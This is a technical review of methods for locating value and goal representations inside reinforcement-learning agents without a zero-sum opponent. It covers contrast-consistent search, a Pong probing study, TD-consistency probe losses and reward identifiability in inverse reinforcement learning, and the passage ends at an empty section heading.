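# Finding value and goal representations in AI agents without a zero-sum opponent

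## Value, goals and what an opponent's view of the game provides

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings and acts, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. In most current agents the program is a neural network, and its developers do not specify how it chooses actions. To find out, researchers have looked inside the network for an estimate of how well the agent is doing and a record of the goal it is pursuing.

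One reason to look for an agent's objective, given by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, is that someone who finds it inside the network might be able to change it and leave the agent's skills intact. Their study, on the video game Pong, used the fact that in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. A number that measures how good a position is must therefore change sign when the same position is viewed from the other side. A researcher can search a network for a quantity that behaves this way without knowing its correct values in advance. An agent that acts alone has no opponent whose view could provide this constraint, and what could replace it is an open question.

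### Value and goal in a small gridworld

In one example, an agent starts on a square of a three-by-three grid and moves up, down, left or right at each step. Reaching the target in the top right corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, always takes a shortest path to the target.

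The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, an agent right beside the target has a return of 1, an agent two steps away has 0.9, one three steps away has 0.81, and one in the opposite corner, four steps away, has 0.729. The value of a state is the expected return from it if the agent keeps following its policy. Nothing in this grid happens by chance, so value and return are equal. An agent that wandered at random would have lower values on the same squares, because it would usually reach the target later.

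The values of successive states constrain one another. The temporal-difference (TD) error of a step is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. For the step from three squares away to two, that is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is zero. When chance is involved, single TD errors can be large, but for the true values they average zero from every state. This requirement is called TD consistency here. Many training algorithms rely on it to train a critic (a network or output head that estimates value) by reducing its TD errors, and use the critic's estimates to identify which of the policy's actions turned out better than expected. The policy, also called the actor, can run without the critic once training ends.

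An agent cannot choose its move from the value of its current square alone. The top left and bottom right squares are both two steps from the target and have value 0.9, yet the agent must go right from one and up from the other. If the target moves to the bottom left corner, both values stay at 0.9, but the correct moves become down and left. A value representation is therefore different from a goal representation. The first is internal activity that stores how good the agent's situation is as a single number. The second stores what the agent is steering towards, such as the target's location, and affects its choice of action. The definition requires this effect because a network could record where an object is without using that information.

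A policy network can in principle choose well without an internal representation of value, although Dumas and his co-authors expected it to need one. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that still allows perfect choices has just two states, "accept" and "reject", and contains no information about how much reward lies ahead.

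Trained networks encode more than they need. Garcin and his co-authors compared agents whose actor and critic have separate networks with agents whose actor and critic share one, using a suite of video games called Procgen. With separate networks, the actor's representation was better for identifying which action the agent had just taken (+23%) and the critic's was worse (−48%), as one would expect if each specialises. But information about value rose in both, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. A policy network may therefore hold a lot of information that can be used to predict value. It is harder to say whether the network represents value itself, since the agent's position and the target's position would together be enough for the prediction.

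### Probes, and a method that needs no labels

To answer such questions, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input). The network stays fixed. Probes are ordinarily supervised, which means every input has a label. For the gridworld, one would record the activations on each square, pair them with the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to those values. But the labels reflect the researcher's idea of what is good for the agent, and the agent may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training.

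Hänni, a co-author of the Pong study, proposed a way around this in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*. The method is to write down the relations a concept must satisfy, then search the network for a feature that satisfies them. If a model assigns unknown utilities to outcomes, a supervised probe has no labels to train on, but researchers could still search for a feature that satisfies the relations a utility should.

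This proposal was prompted by contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth in language models that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe without labels by requiring its outputs on paired inputs to stand in a known relation. The researchers take yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), so that one text is true and the other false. They run both texts through the language model and record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so the researchers subtract from each activation the average over all texts with the same ending. The probe then turns what remains into a probability p that the text is true.

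Two terms make up the quantity that training minimises, the loss:

- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text meets that condition but contains no information. The second term penalizes such a probe, because the term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings.

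Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt to mislead the model. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS evidently relied on something other than the model's output.

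### What the probe picks up

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) soon questioned whether that something was truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they proved that the loss cannot single out truth. If h is any property that sorts the questions into two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a probe can output h on the "Yes" text and 1 − h on the "No" text. The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero, and the loss is at its minimum. This is true even if h is whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not whether a weighted sum of activations can express them or whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues used experiments to study those questions.

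Researchers took film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, then appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at sorting the reviews by sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" without error. In a more natural version, a character named Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In both cases, the probes had found the most prominent two-way distinction in the activations.

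The first result is puzzling because both texts of a pair end in the same random word, and a feature that stays the same within a pair should fail the consistency test. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that networks represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. A combination such as "either the answer is 'positive' or the last word is 'Banana', but not both" flips within each pair, and subtracting averages over the whole dataset does not remove it. To address this, they average the two activations of each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and normalise each cluster separately. On the random-word prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe.

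The confidence term is part of the problem. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on each term alone. On Amazon reviews, the confidence term gave 94% accuracy, about as good as full CCS, and the consistency term gave 67%. Accuracy without the confidence term stayed low even when they ruled out the constant answer by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and removing directions in which the data do not vary at all. So besides excluding constant answers, the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. That helps when the wanted feature is the one that varies most, as it often is in carefully built pairs, but otherwise it pulls the probe towards the wrong feature.

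Later methods are more accurate than CCS but have not solved this problem. *Internal coherence maximisation* searches for a set of labels that a language model can predict well from one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it reached 90.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark, where CCS reached 63.0% at its best layer. The method needs a model that can predict one label from others in a prompt, which a game-playing network cannot do. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most methods they tested still pick out the most salient feature. For instance, when the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the methods tended to sort them by political leaning. None of the techniques, including combinations of several probes, was reliable.

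### The Pong study

Dumas and colleagues applied CCS to game positions instead of statements. They trained agents to play Pong, in which two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen, and a player who lets the ball past loses the point. The training used proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that trains an actor (the policy) together with a critic (which estimates value). Each agent played first against itself, then against a mixture of itself and its earlier versions. Some agents used one image-processing network for both actor and critic. The study focused on the most capable agent with a separate network for each, which made it possible to probe the policy separately from the critic.

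The pairs came from the game itself. Two agents played each other, and at every time step the researchers recorded the position as each player saw it: s from the first player's side, s′ from the second's. They fed both views through the network, took the activations at a chosen layer, and trained a probe f to output a number between −1 and 1. Where a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to one, the two players' values add up to zero. The consistency term was accordingly

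(f(s) + f(s′))²

A probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy this, just as a constant 0.5 satisfies the consistency term for truth. The study therefore added what its authors called an informative term,

(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²

which is lowest when both outputs lie at one end of the scale or the other. A weight α set how much this term counted relative to the first.

For comparison, they also trained supervised probes on every layer to predict the outputs of the agent's own value head, the last stage of the critic. This baseline tests whether a layer contains enough information to reproduce the critic's estimate.

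With some versions of the informative term, the unsupervised probe had some success recovering value in the late layers of the critic. Value is easiest to find there because training forces it to be readable from the critic's last layer. In the policy network, only the supervised probe recovered value. The unsupervised probe instead found which side of the screen the ball was on and which side it was approaching. The same two features dominated the middle layers, and changing α made little difference.

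Both features pass the consistency test as well as value does. If the ball is in one player's half, the other player sees it in the opponent's half, and if it is approaching one player, it is moving away from the other. If we code each feature as +1 in one case and −1 in the other, its values from the two views always sum to zero. Many other quantities would pass too. If we compute anything from the agent's view and subtract the same thing computed from the opponent's view, the difference changes sign when the players swap. One example is how much higher the agent's paddle is than the opponent's, which is a rather poor guide to who will win the point. Farquhar and his co-authors proved the corresponding result for truth. In both settings, a given probe may be unable to express every such quantity.

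The informative term then tips the balance against value. In the middle of a rally between good players neither side is clearly winning, so the true value is close to zero, and the term penalises outputs close to zero. The losses for a few possible outputs follow directly from the two formulas:

| What the probe outputs | f(s) and f(s′) | Consistency term | Informative term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
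| Value in mid-rally, slight advantage | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Value once the ball has passed a paddle | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Which side the ball is on | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

A probe for the ball's side gets a perfect score at nearly every moment, while a probe for value gets one only when the point is decided. This difference probably mattered a good deal in practice, because the agent's critic evaluated positions poorly, rating them as roughly even until the ball had gone past. The study suggests repeating the work on a game in which an agent can estimate its prospects better throughout.

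Dumas and colleagues tried the normalisation from the original CCS work, though they did not test it thoroughly. Subtracting an average over all texts that end in "Yes" removes the ending because every text in that group shares it. The ball moves from side to side within each player's views, so subtracting an average over those views does not remove its position. Clustering by pair averages, the remedy for random words, should not help either. If the network encodes the ball's side as a direction that reverses between the two views, averaging the pair cancels it, and the clusters cannot reflect it. A researcher can still remove the feature by hand after identifying it. Dumas and colleagues thought this feasible in Pong but doubtful in richer games, where nobody can list all the salient features in advance. Removing features by hand also brings back some of the supervision that the method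 was meant to avoid. It may remove part of the value estimate too, since a ball moving towards the agent is presumably worse for it, on average, than one moving away.

The study is an early exploration, and its evidence is recordings of games with the probes' outputs beside them. The authors did not measure how well any probe matched the discounted rewards the agent later received or the critic's estimate, so it is unclear how closely the late-layer probe tracked value or how good the supervised probe on the policy was. Even a good score for the supervised probe would have been hard to interpret, because the critic's estimates hardly changed until the point was lost, and a probe could match most of its labels by reading the ball's position. A reader of the study proposed a sharper test using artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing margins, to check whether the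 probe's output changes as an expected reward should.

The same reader asked whether the group had thought of ways to search for value in single-player games or in games that are not zero-sum. The group had not got to this, but shared notes by Robert Klassert, one of the four authors, on how to train a probe on a single agent's policy. The notes suggest penalising the probe's TD errors, matching its outputs to the actual returns, rewarding it for variance across states, and requiring the policy's values to exceed those of noisier copies of the same policy. The reader felt that using true rewards was a kind of cheating and suggested looking at a feature's effects on behaviour instead. But, as the reader also pointed out, an agent acts on what it expects to happen, which can differ from what does happen, so inferring its goals from its behaviour may also require working out its beliefs.

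## What the proposed constraints can and cannot identify

Klassert's notes start from an agent that already acts well and leave its network unchanged. The researcher runs the policy and several noisier copies of it in the environment, recording the states, rewards and activations. A probe then turns the activations for each state into a number between −1 and 1, which training should bring close to the state's value. The policy and each noisy copy have separate probes. The notes describe a plan and contain no results, but mathematical analysis can still reveal a good deal about it.

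### The four loss terms

Training would minimise a weighted sum of some or all of four terms. In the formulas, v(s) is the probe's output for state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the averages cover all recorded steps.

- squared TD error: the average of [v(sₜ) − (rₜ₊₁ + γv(sₜ₊₁))]²
- squared distance from returns: the average of [v(sₜ) − Gₜ]², where Gₜ is the return from step t
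- negative variance: minus the average of [v(sₜ) − v̄]², where v̄ is the probe's mean output
- dominance over noisier policies: the sum, over states and noisy copies, of [v(s) − vᵢ(s) − uᵢ(s)²]², where vᵢ is the probe for copy i

The TD term requires each state's value to fit the reward and the value that come next. (The formula drops v(sₜ₊₁) on the last step of an episode, because no state follows.) Even with the right rewards, the term can favor incorrect values when the environment or the policy is random, because training squares the error of each step before averaging. Suppose an agent moves from state A to B or C with equal probability, B always leads to a reward of 1, C always leads to a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With these values, the two possible steps out of A have TD errors of 0.5 and −0.5, which average zero,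 but their squares average 0.25. A probe can halve the total loss by outputting 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, even though the outcome is certain in both states. The problem disappears when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) points out that the TD error of a single step then equals the average error for its state.

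Fitting the probe directly to the returns also avoids the problem. The mean of the returns minimizes the average squared error, so in this example the probe would learn 0.5, 1 and 0. According to the notes, this term might also be more stable, because the probe's own outputs no longer appear in its targets. But this is ordinary supervised probing, and the labels come from the researcher's reward, which may not be what the agent pursues.

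The variance term is meant to exclude constant outputs, but it also favours whatever varies most, much as the confidence term does in CCS.

The dominance term encodes the assumption that a near-optimal policy does at least as well from every state as a noisier version of itself. The policy's lead over copy i is uᵢ(s)², where uᵢ is learned and the square keeps the lead from being negative. The formula contains no reward, so the term is fully unsupervised, but constant probes satisfy it. If the policy's probe always outputs 0.5, a copy's probe always outputs 0.3 and the lead is always 0.2, the loss is zero. Adding the variance term does not help much, because the copies' probes can output values close to −1 everywhere. Almost any output of the policy's probe is then higher, so that probe can follow the feature that varies most. The assumption can also be false in particular states. An agent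 stuck pushing against a wall may do worse there than a noisy copy, which eventually moves away.

### A corridor with three states

With known rewards, TD consistency is in one respect stricter than requiring value to change sign between two opposing players. Hänni noted that if value changes sign between the players, so does any odd function of value, such as its cube. TD consistency can distinguish value from its cube. Suppose an agent walks through three states in a row, receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the TD errors are all zero. The cubes of these values are about 0.53, 0.73 and 1, and their first two TD errors are not zero.

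In a three-step episode with a single reward of 1 at the end, a probe that outputs 0 everywhere is wrong only on the final step, so its loss, the mean squared TD error, is 1/3. If the episode has 100 steps, the loss is only 1/100. Training may then reduce the loss very little by moving the probe away from a constant output. The notes add the variance term for cases like this, where rewards are sparse.

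The table shows what the variance term does in the three-state corridor. The combined loss is the mean squared TD error minus a weight w times the variance.

| Outputs for the three states | Mean squared TD error | Variance | Loss at w = 1 | Loss at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.81, 0.9, 1 (true values) | 0 | 0.006 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| 0.53, 0.9, 1 | 0.026 | 0.041 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
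| −1, 1, 1 | 1.207 | 0.889 | 0.318 | −0.571 |

The true values lie close together, so the term barely rewards them. The labelling (−1, 1, 1), which rates the first state as terrible and the other two as perfect, has a lower loss than the true values once w exceeds about 1.4. Smaller weights also distort the result. At w = 1, a probe can reduce its loss by lowering its output for the first state from the true value of 0.81 to 0.53. Any positive weight shifts the minimum at least a little, because spreading the outputs slightly adds almost no TD error. At large weights, only the limits of −1 and 1 stop the outputs from growing without bound.

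The safe range for w is narrower in longer episodes. In the 100-step corridor, a probe that labels the first half −1 and the second half 1 makes one large error at the midpoint and errors of 0.1 on nearly all other steps, for a mean squared TD error of 0.046. Its variance is 1, against 0.043 for the true values, so it scores better than the true values once w exceeds about 0.05. Sparse rewards are the reason for adding the variance term, but when rewards are sparse, even a small w favours a feature with two values. Dumas and colleagues found features of this kind in Pong instead of value.

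Hänni suggested another way to exclude useless probes in two-player games: label a few positions just before a guaranteed win or loss. Similarly, in the corridor, the researcher can give the rewarded step extra weight. The true values have no TD error on any step, so they still minimize the loss however the steps are weighted, at least when nothing happens by chance. But the result then depends more on the researcher's idea of which moments matter.

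Long horizons cause another difficulty, which Fujimoto and colleagues analysed. If every value is too high by the same amount c, the errors in the present and next states nearly cancel, and the TD error is only c(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 100 have TD errors of 1. Values that are off by 1 in random directions have TD errors of the same average size. In a complete episode, the last step limits such an offset because there is no next state to cancel it, but that is only one step among many. If the recordings stop before the last step, nothing limits the offset. In the corridor, the outputs 0.81k, 0.9k and k are then consistent for every k, including negative ones, which would reverse good and bad.

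These problems also arose on standard benchmarks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained one set of value networks to minimise squared TD error directly and another with an iterative method that holds the target fixed between updates. Even on a million steps gathered by the policy being evaluated, the directly trained networks had smaller TD errors but less accurate values. A low TD loss is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found value, and comparing its output with actual returns is a better check.

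Even a probe that outputs exactly 0.81, 0.9 and 1 may be reading a step counter. The agent is always in the first state at step one, the second at step two and the third at step three, so a network that keeps track of time contains all the information the probe needs. The probe would have no TD error and would match every return. It would also pass a calibration test that Hänni proposed, which collects the states whose estimated value falls in a narrow band and checks that their average outcome falls there too. To tell whether the probe is reading value or time, a researcher has to vary the environment so that the time step no longer determines the value, for example by starting some episodes in the second state. Many games need this precaution, because if the start, the game and the policy are all deterministic, every episode is the same and the time step alone determines the return.

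### When the reward is unknown

The reader who felt that using true rewards was a kind of cheating wanted a method that does not assume what the agent is after. TD consistency alone cannot be that method, because any function v of the state satisfies it under some reward. If the reward for going from s to s′ is v(s) − γv(s′), the TD error is zero on every step. For example, arbitrary outputs of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7 in the corridor are the true values if the three steps have rewards of 0.65, −1.13 and 0.7. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that, with the policy and environment fixed, value functions correspond one-to-one with reward functions that depend only on the state.

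One might hope that the agent's skill would narrow the choice, since a skilled agent should be acting well by whatever reward it has learned to pursue. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that it does not. They considered agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, so that every action has some probability. For any such policy π and any function v, the reward

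f(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + τ log π(a|s)

makes π the optimal policy and v its value function. Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow action a, and τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The first two parts of the formula make the values consistent, as before, and the last part makes the agent's actual choices the best ones.

This is possible because a policy supplies fewer independent numbers than a reward function contains. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

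The free-reward argument assumes that the reward can vary without restriction from step to step. A researcher who instead assumes that the corridor has just one reward, at an unknown step, can exclude all outputs except (k, 0, 0), (0.9k, k, 0) and (0.81k, 0.9k, k), where k is the size of the reward. This assumption could be useful in practice, since the designers of many environments give rewards only at a few events. But an agent may have learned to pursue something that it gets a little of at every step, and a search for sparse rewards would miss it.

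### Why a policy may store no value

Value may be hard to recognise among the quantities in a network, but the policy network may also not contain it at all. To choose an action, an agent needs to know only which one is best. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If two actions have values of 0.8 and 1, the agent should take the second, just as it should if the values are −5.2 and −5. Adding a constant to every action value in a state does not change the choice, and the constant can be different in every state. The level of the action values reflects how good the situation is, but only the differences between them matter for choosing an action.

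The same holds for an agent that chooses partly at random. For a soft-optimal policy, the kind in Cao and his co-authors' theorem, the action probabilities satisfy

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ

where V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) is the value of the state, with the random-choice bonus included. If all the action values in a state rise by 3, V(s) also rises by 3, and the probabilities stay as they were. With τ = 0.2, both pairs of action values in the example above give the better action a probability of 73%. From the network's outputs a researcher can work out that one action is better than another by 0.2, but cannot recover the level of either.

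A change in the reward can even make the value of every state zero without changing the behaviour. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step, where Φ is any function of the state. This lowers the value of each state by Φ(s) but does not change the agent's choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a proof that soft-optimal action probabilities cannot be used to detect such a term. If Φ is the original agent's value function, every step forward in the corridor has a reward of 0, and waiting in the first state has a reward of −0.081. An agent trained on these rewards would walk to the exit like the original one, but its value would be zero in every state, and it would never have to look more than one step ahead.

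Some agents do compare the states they could reach next, and these need an evaluation of states. Even then the evaluation can be crude. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, argued that what matters for a policy is whether the states are in the right order, and that the accuracy of their values is secondary. Internal scores of 1, 2 and 3 would guide an agent along the corridor as well as 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They violate TD consistency for the true reward, so a probe trained to satisfy it might pass over the scores that the agent uses. (An agent that has to choose between gambles needs more than the order, since it must weigh a small chance of a great gain against a safe smaller one.)

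For some tasks, value is much harder to compute than the right action. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed decision problems around the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of logic gates. They showed that a network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of units can represent the optimal policy in these problems. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such network can represent the optimal values. They designed the problems to create this gap between policy and value, so the result does not show how often it occurs in ordinary games. But it rules out a general argument that a network which acts perfectly must be able to compute value internally.

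The evidence from trained networks is compatible with this. Actors with their own network held more information about value, even though nothing trains a separate actor to predict it. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's estimates might teach the actor to extract value information, or they might lead the agent to visit situations whose observations contain more of it. With separate networks, the observations contained more value information, but the share of it that the actor extracted did not change significantly. This supports the second explanation, at least for proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that Dumas and colleagues used. The extra information that a probe could find in the actor came from the images, so it is not evidence that the actor computed value.

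When the actor and critic share a network, finding a value representation is even weaker evidence of how the agent chooses actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the actor needs features that help it choose actions and the critic needs features that predict returns, and that these needs are related but not identical. If the critic's loss dominates training, the shared layers can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. A value feature in those layers may serve only the critic.

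### Goals encoded for value

Conversely, states with equal values can call for different actions, as the gridworld squares did. In the assembly-line example of Garcin and colleagues, the critic's most compressed representation encodes how much reward lies ahead but not whether the part under inspection is defective. An agent given only this representation could do no better than reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

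*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a goal as part of their input and learn from recorded data to reach many goals. A planner picks an intermediate goal and passes it as a short code to a controller, which chooses the actions. A common method learns the code while training a value estimate, on the assumption that a code sufficient for predicting value is also sufficient for choosing actions.

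The assumption fails for an agent that moves left or right along a line of integers, one step at a time, and receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The distance to the goal determines the value exactly. But a controller that receives only this distance gets the same input whether the goal is one step to the agent's left or one step to its right, so it cannot reliably select the correct direction.

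Hyeon and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let S be the state, G the goal, Z the code for the goal, V the value and A the best action. A code is value-sufficient if G gives no further information about V once S and Z are known, and action-sufficient if G gives no further information about A. They proved that a value-sufficient code falls short of action sufficiency by

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

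Each I measures how much information something adds about the best action when the state and value are already known. The first I is for the full goal, and the second is for the code. The first is large if many goals are equally far away in different directions. Training on value does not push the code to include the information it lacks.

Action sufficiency and value sufficiency were measured exactly in a four-by-four grid world where an agent picks up and puts down two coloured cubes. Across many codes, success was much more closely associated with action sufficiency than with value sufficiency. A code that gave the directions to the goal but not the distances tended to succeed, while a code consisting of the value alone did not contain the direction the agent needed to go.

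The difference was also large in simulated robot tasks, where Hyeon and colleagues compared codes trained on value with codes trained together with the controller. Training the codes with the controller raised the success rate from 16% to 41% in a task with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. When the agent saw camera images, the rate on the cube task rose from 5% to 53%. The value estimates increased fairly reliably along the best routes to the goal, so poor estimates did not cause the difference. The codes trained on value also did worse when the researchers replaced the planner's choices with correct intermediate goals.

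Researchers trained these codes for a purpose, whereas a search looks for a goal representation that an agent formed on its own. The distinction between value and direction still applies to a search. A probe that satisfies all four of Klassert's terms could match the agent's value in every state without indicating where the agent is heading. The code for directions can steer an agent well, but it would score poorly if judged by how well it predicts returns.

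### Searching for concepts by their relations

Klassert's plan is one example of searching for concepts by the relations they satisfy. Hänni, writing for a team of researchers, recommended checking whether another natural feature would also satisfy the chosen relations. If so, the researcher adds a relation that the wanted concept satisfies and the rival does not. With too few relations, the search finds a rival, but with too many it may look for something the network does not contain, because the network does not divide up the world as people do. The team had not run most of the experiments it proposed, but several of them need no opponent.

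One is a test for search. An agent that plans by considering several options, estimating the value of each and taking the best must satisfy

value of the present situation = maximum of the values of the options

Hänni suggested looking for features related in this way in an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Finding them would help show where the network compares plans, and perhaps let researchers give the comparison a new target. But other quantities also satisfy the relation. Any increasing function of the values does, because applying it does not change which option is highest. So can a quantity the agent has no use for. For example, the greatest height the character can still reach is the maximum of the greatest heights it could reach after each possible move.

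Another idea uses the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory the options are lotteries, which give various outcomes with stated probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms set out what consistent preferences between lotteries require, and an agent that meets them acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility. Hänni proposed looking for a feature f(L, M) between −1 and 1 that is negative if the model prefers lottery L and positive if it prefers M. Each axiom becomes a loss term:

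- completeness: f(L, M) and f(M, L) are −1 and 1, in one order or the other
- transitivity: a model that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N
- independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference
- continuity: if M lies between L and N, replacing a very small part of L or N with the other does not change which side of M it is on

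The completeness condition supplies a sign change without an opponent, since the researcher only has to swap the order of the two lotteries. It has the same weakness as the sign change in Pong, because the difference between the lotteries in any quantity also changes sign when they are swapped, and so passes the test.

The remaining axioms remove some of these differences, but by Hänni's own account they leave far too many. The expectation of any random variable satisfies them all. If a trip north brings 40 millimetres of rain and a trip south brings 10, a fair coin toss between them has an expected rainfall of 25 millimetres. This is the average of the two, just as the utility of a mixed lottery should be the average of its parts' utilities. Ranking lotteries by expected rainfall is also complete, transitive, independent and continuous. A language model that can estimate rainfall may well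 contain such a feature, even if rain has no effect on its choices.

Hänni suggested prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its utilities more prominent than other quantities. CCS's results on prompts where random words were the most prominent feature suggest that finding the utilities would depend heavily on how well this worked. A researcher would also need a way to check whether it had worked, which the axioms cannot provide.

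The last idea comes from physics. Hänni proposed searching a network trained to simulate physical systems for features that stay constant as a system evolves but differ between systems, as energy and momentum do. A weighted sum of two conserved quantities is also conserved, so it was an open question whether the search would find the familiar quantities or only mixtures of them.

TD consistency is a relation of this type. In the corridor, the values of the three states are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Multiplying each by 0.9 for every step already taken gives 0.81 in all three. In a deterministic environment, this discounted value stays constant until a reward arrives. Klassert's TD and variance terms therefore favour nearly the same quantities as the search for energy, except that the variance term also credits changes within an episode. Crediting only differences between episodes would remove the advantage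 of labelling the first half of a corridor −1 and the second half 1, but it would not rule out features that differ between episodes for reasons unrelated to value.

The relation might suit goals better than values. If a target stays in one place during an episode and moves between episodes, a record of its location is constant within each episode and varies between them, so researchers can find it without using rewards. Records of the wall layout and background colour may follow the same pattern, but a researcher can hold both fixed and move only the target. A feature that still varies between episodes then depends on the target's location. A relation between recorded activations cannot show whether the agent uses that feature to choose its actions.

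## Inferring a goal from behaviour alone

An agent's goal affects what it does, so a researcher might infer the goal from behaviour without examining the network's activations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the agent's policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell studied the case in which the agent behaves optimally. A candidate reward then explains the policy if, in every state, no other action would bring the agent more discounted reward than the one it takes. For a known environment with finitely many states, these conditions are linear inequalities, which a computer can check quickly.

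Too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits any policy.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Excluding the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Potential shaping turns one such reward into others by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ can be any potential. Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or crosses to the other room. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the best policy is to go to B and stay there. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions of it, with Φ(A) = 0.

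| Step | Original reward | Shaped, Φ(B) = 10 | Shaped, Φ(B) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross from A to B | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cross from B to A | 0 | −10 | 10 |

All three rewards have the same best policy. In the last column, the agent loses 8 on entering B and gains 10 on leaving, but it should still go to B and stay. Staying forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while leaving once and coming back is worth only 19. Along any path, the potential added on reaching a state cancels the potential subtracted on the next step. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

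Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. In a single known environment, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour, because an optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much. For example, a penalty of 1,000 for leaving B would also fit the agent's behaviour.

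Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with its action values raised by the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

### Choosing the environments

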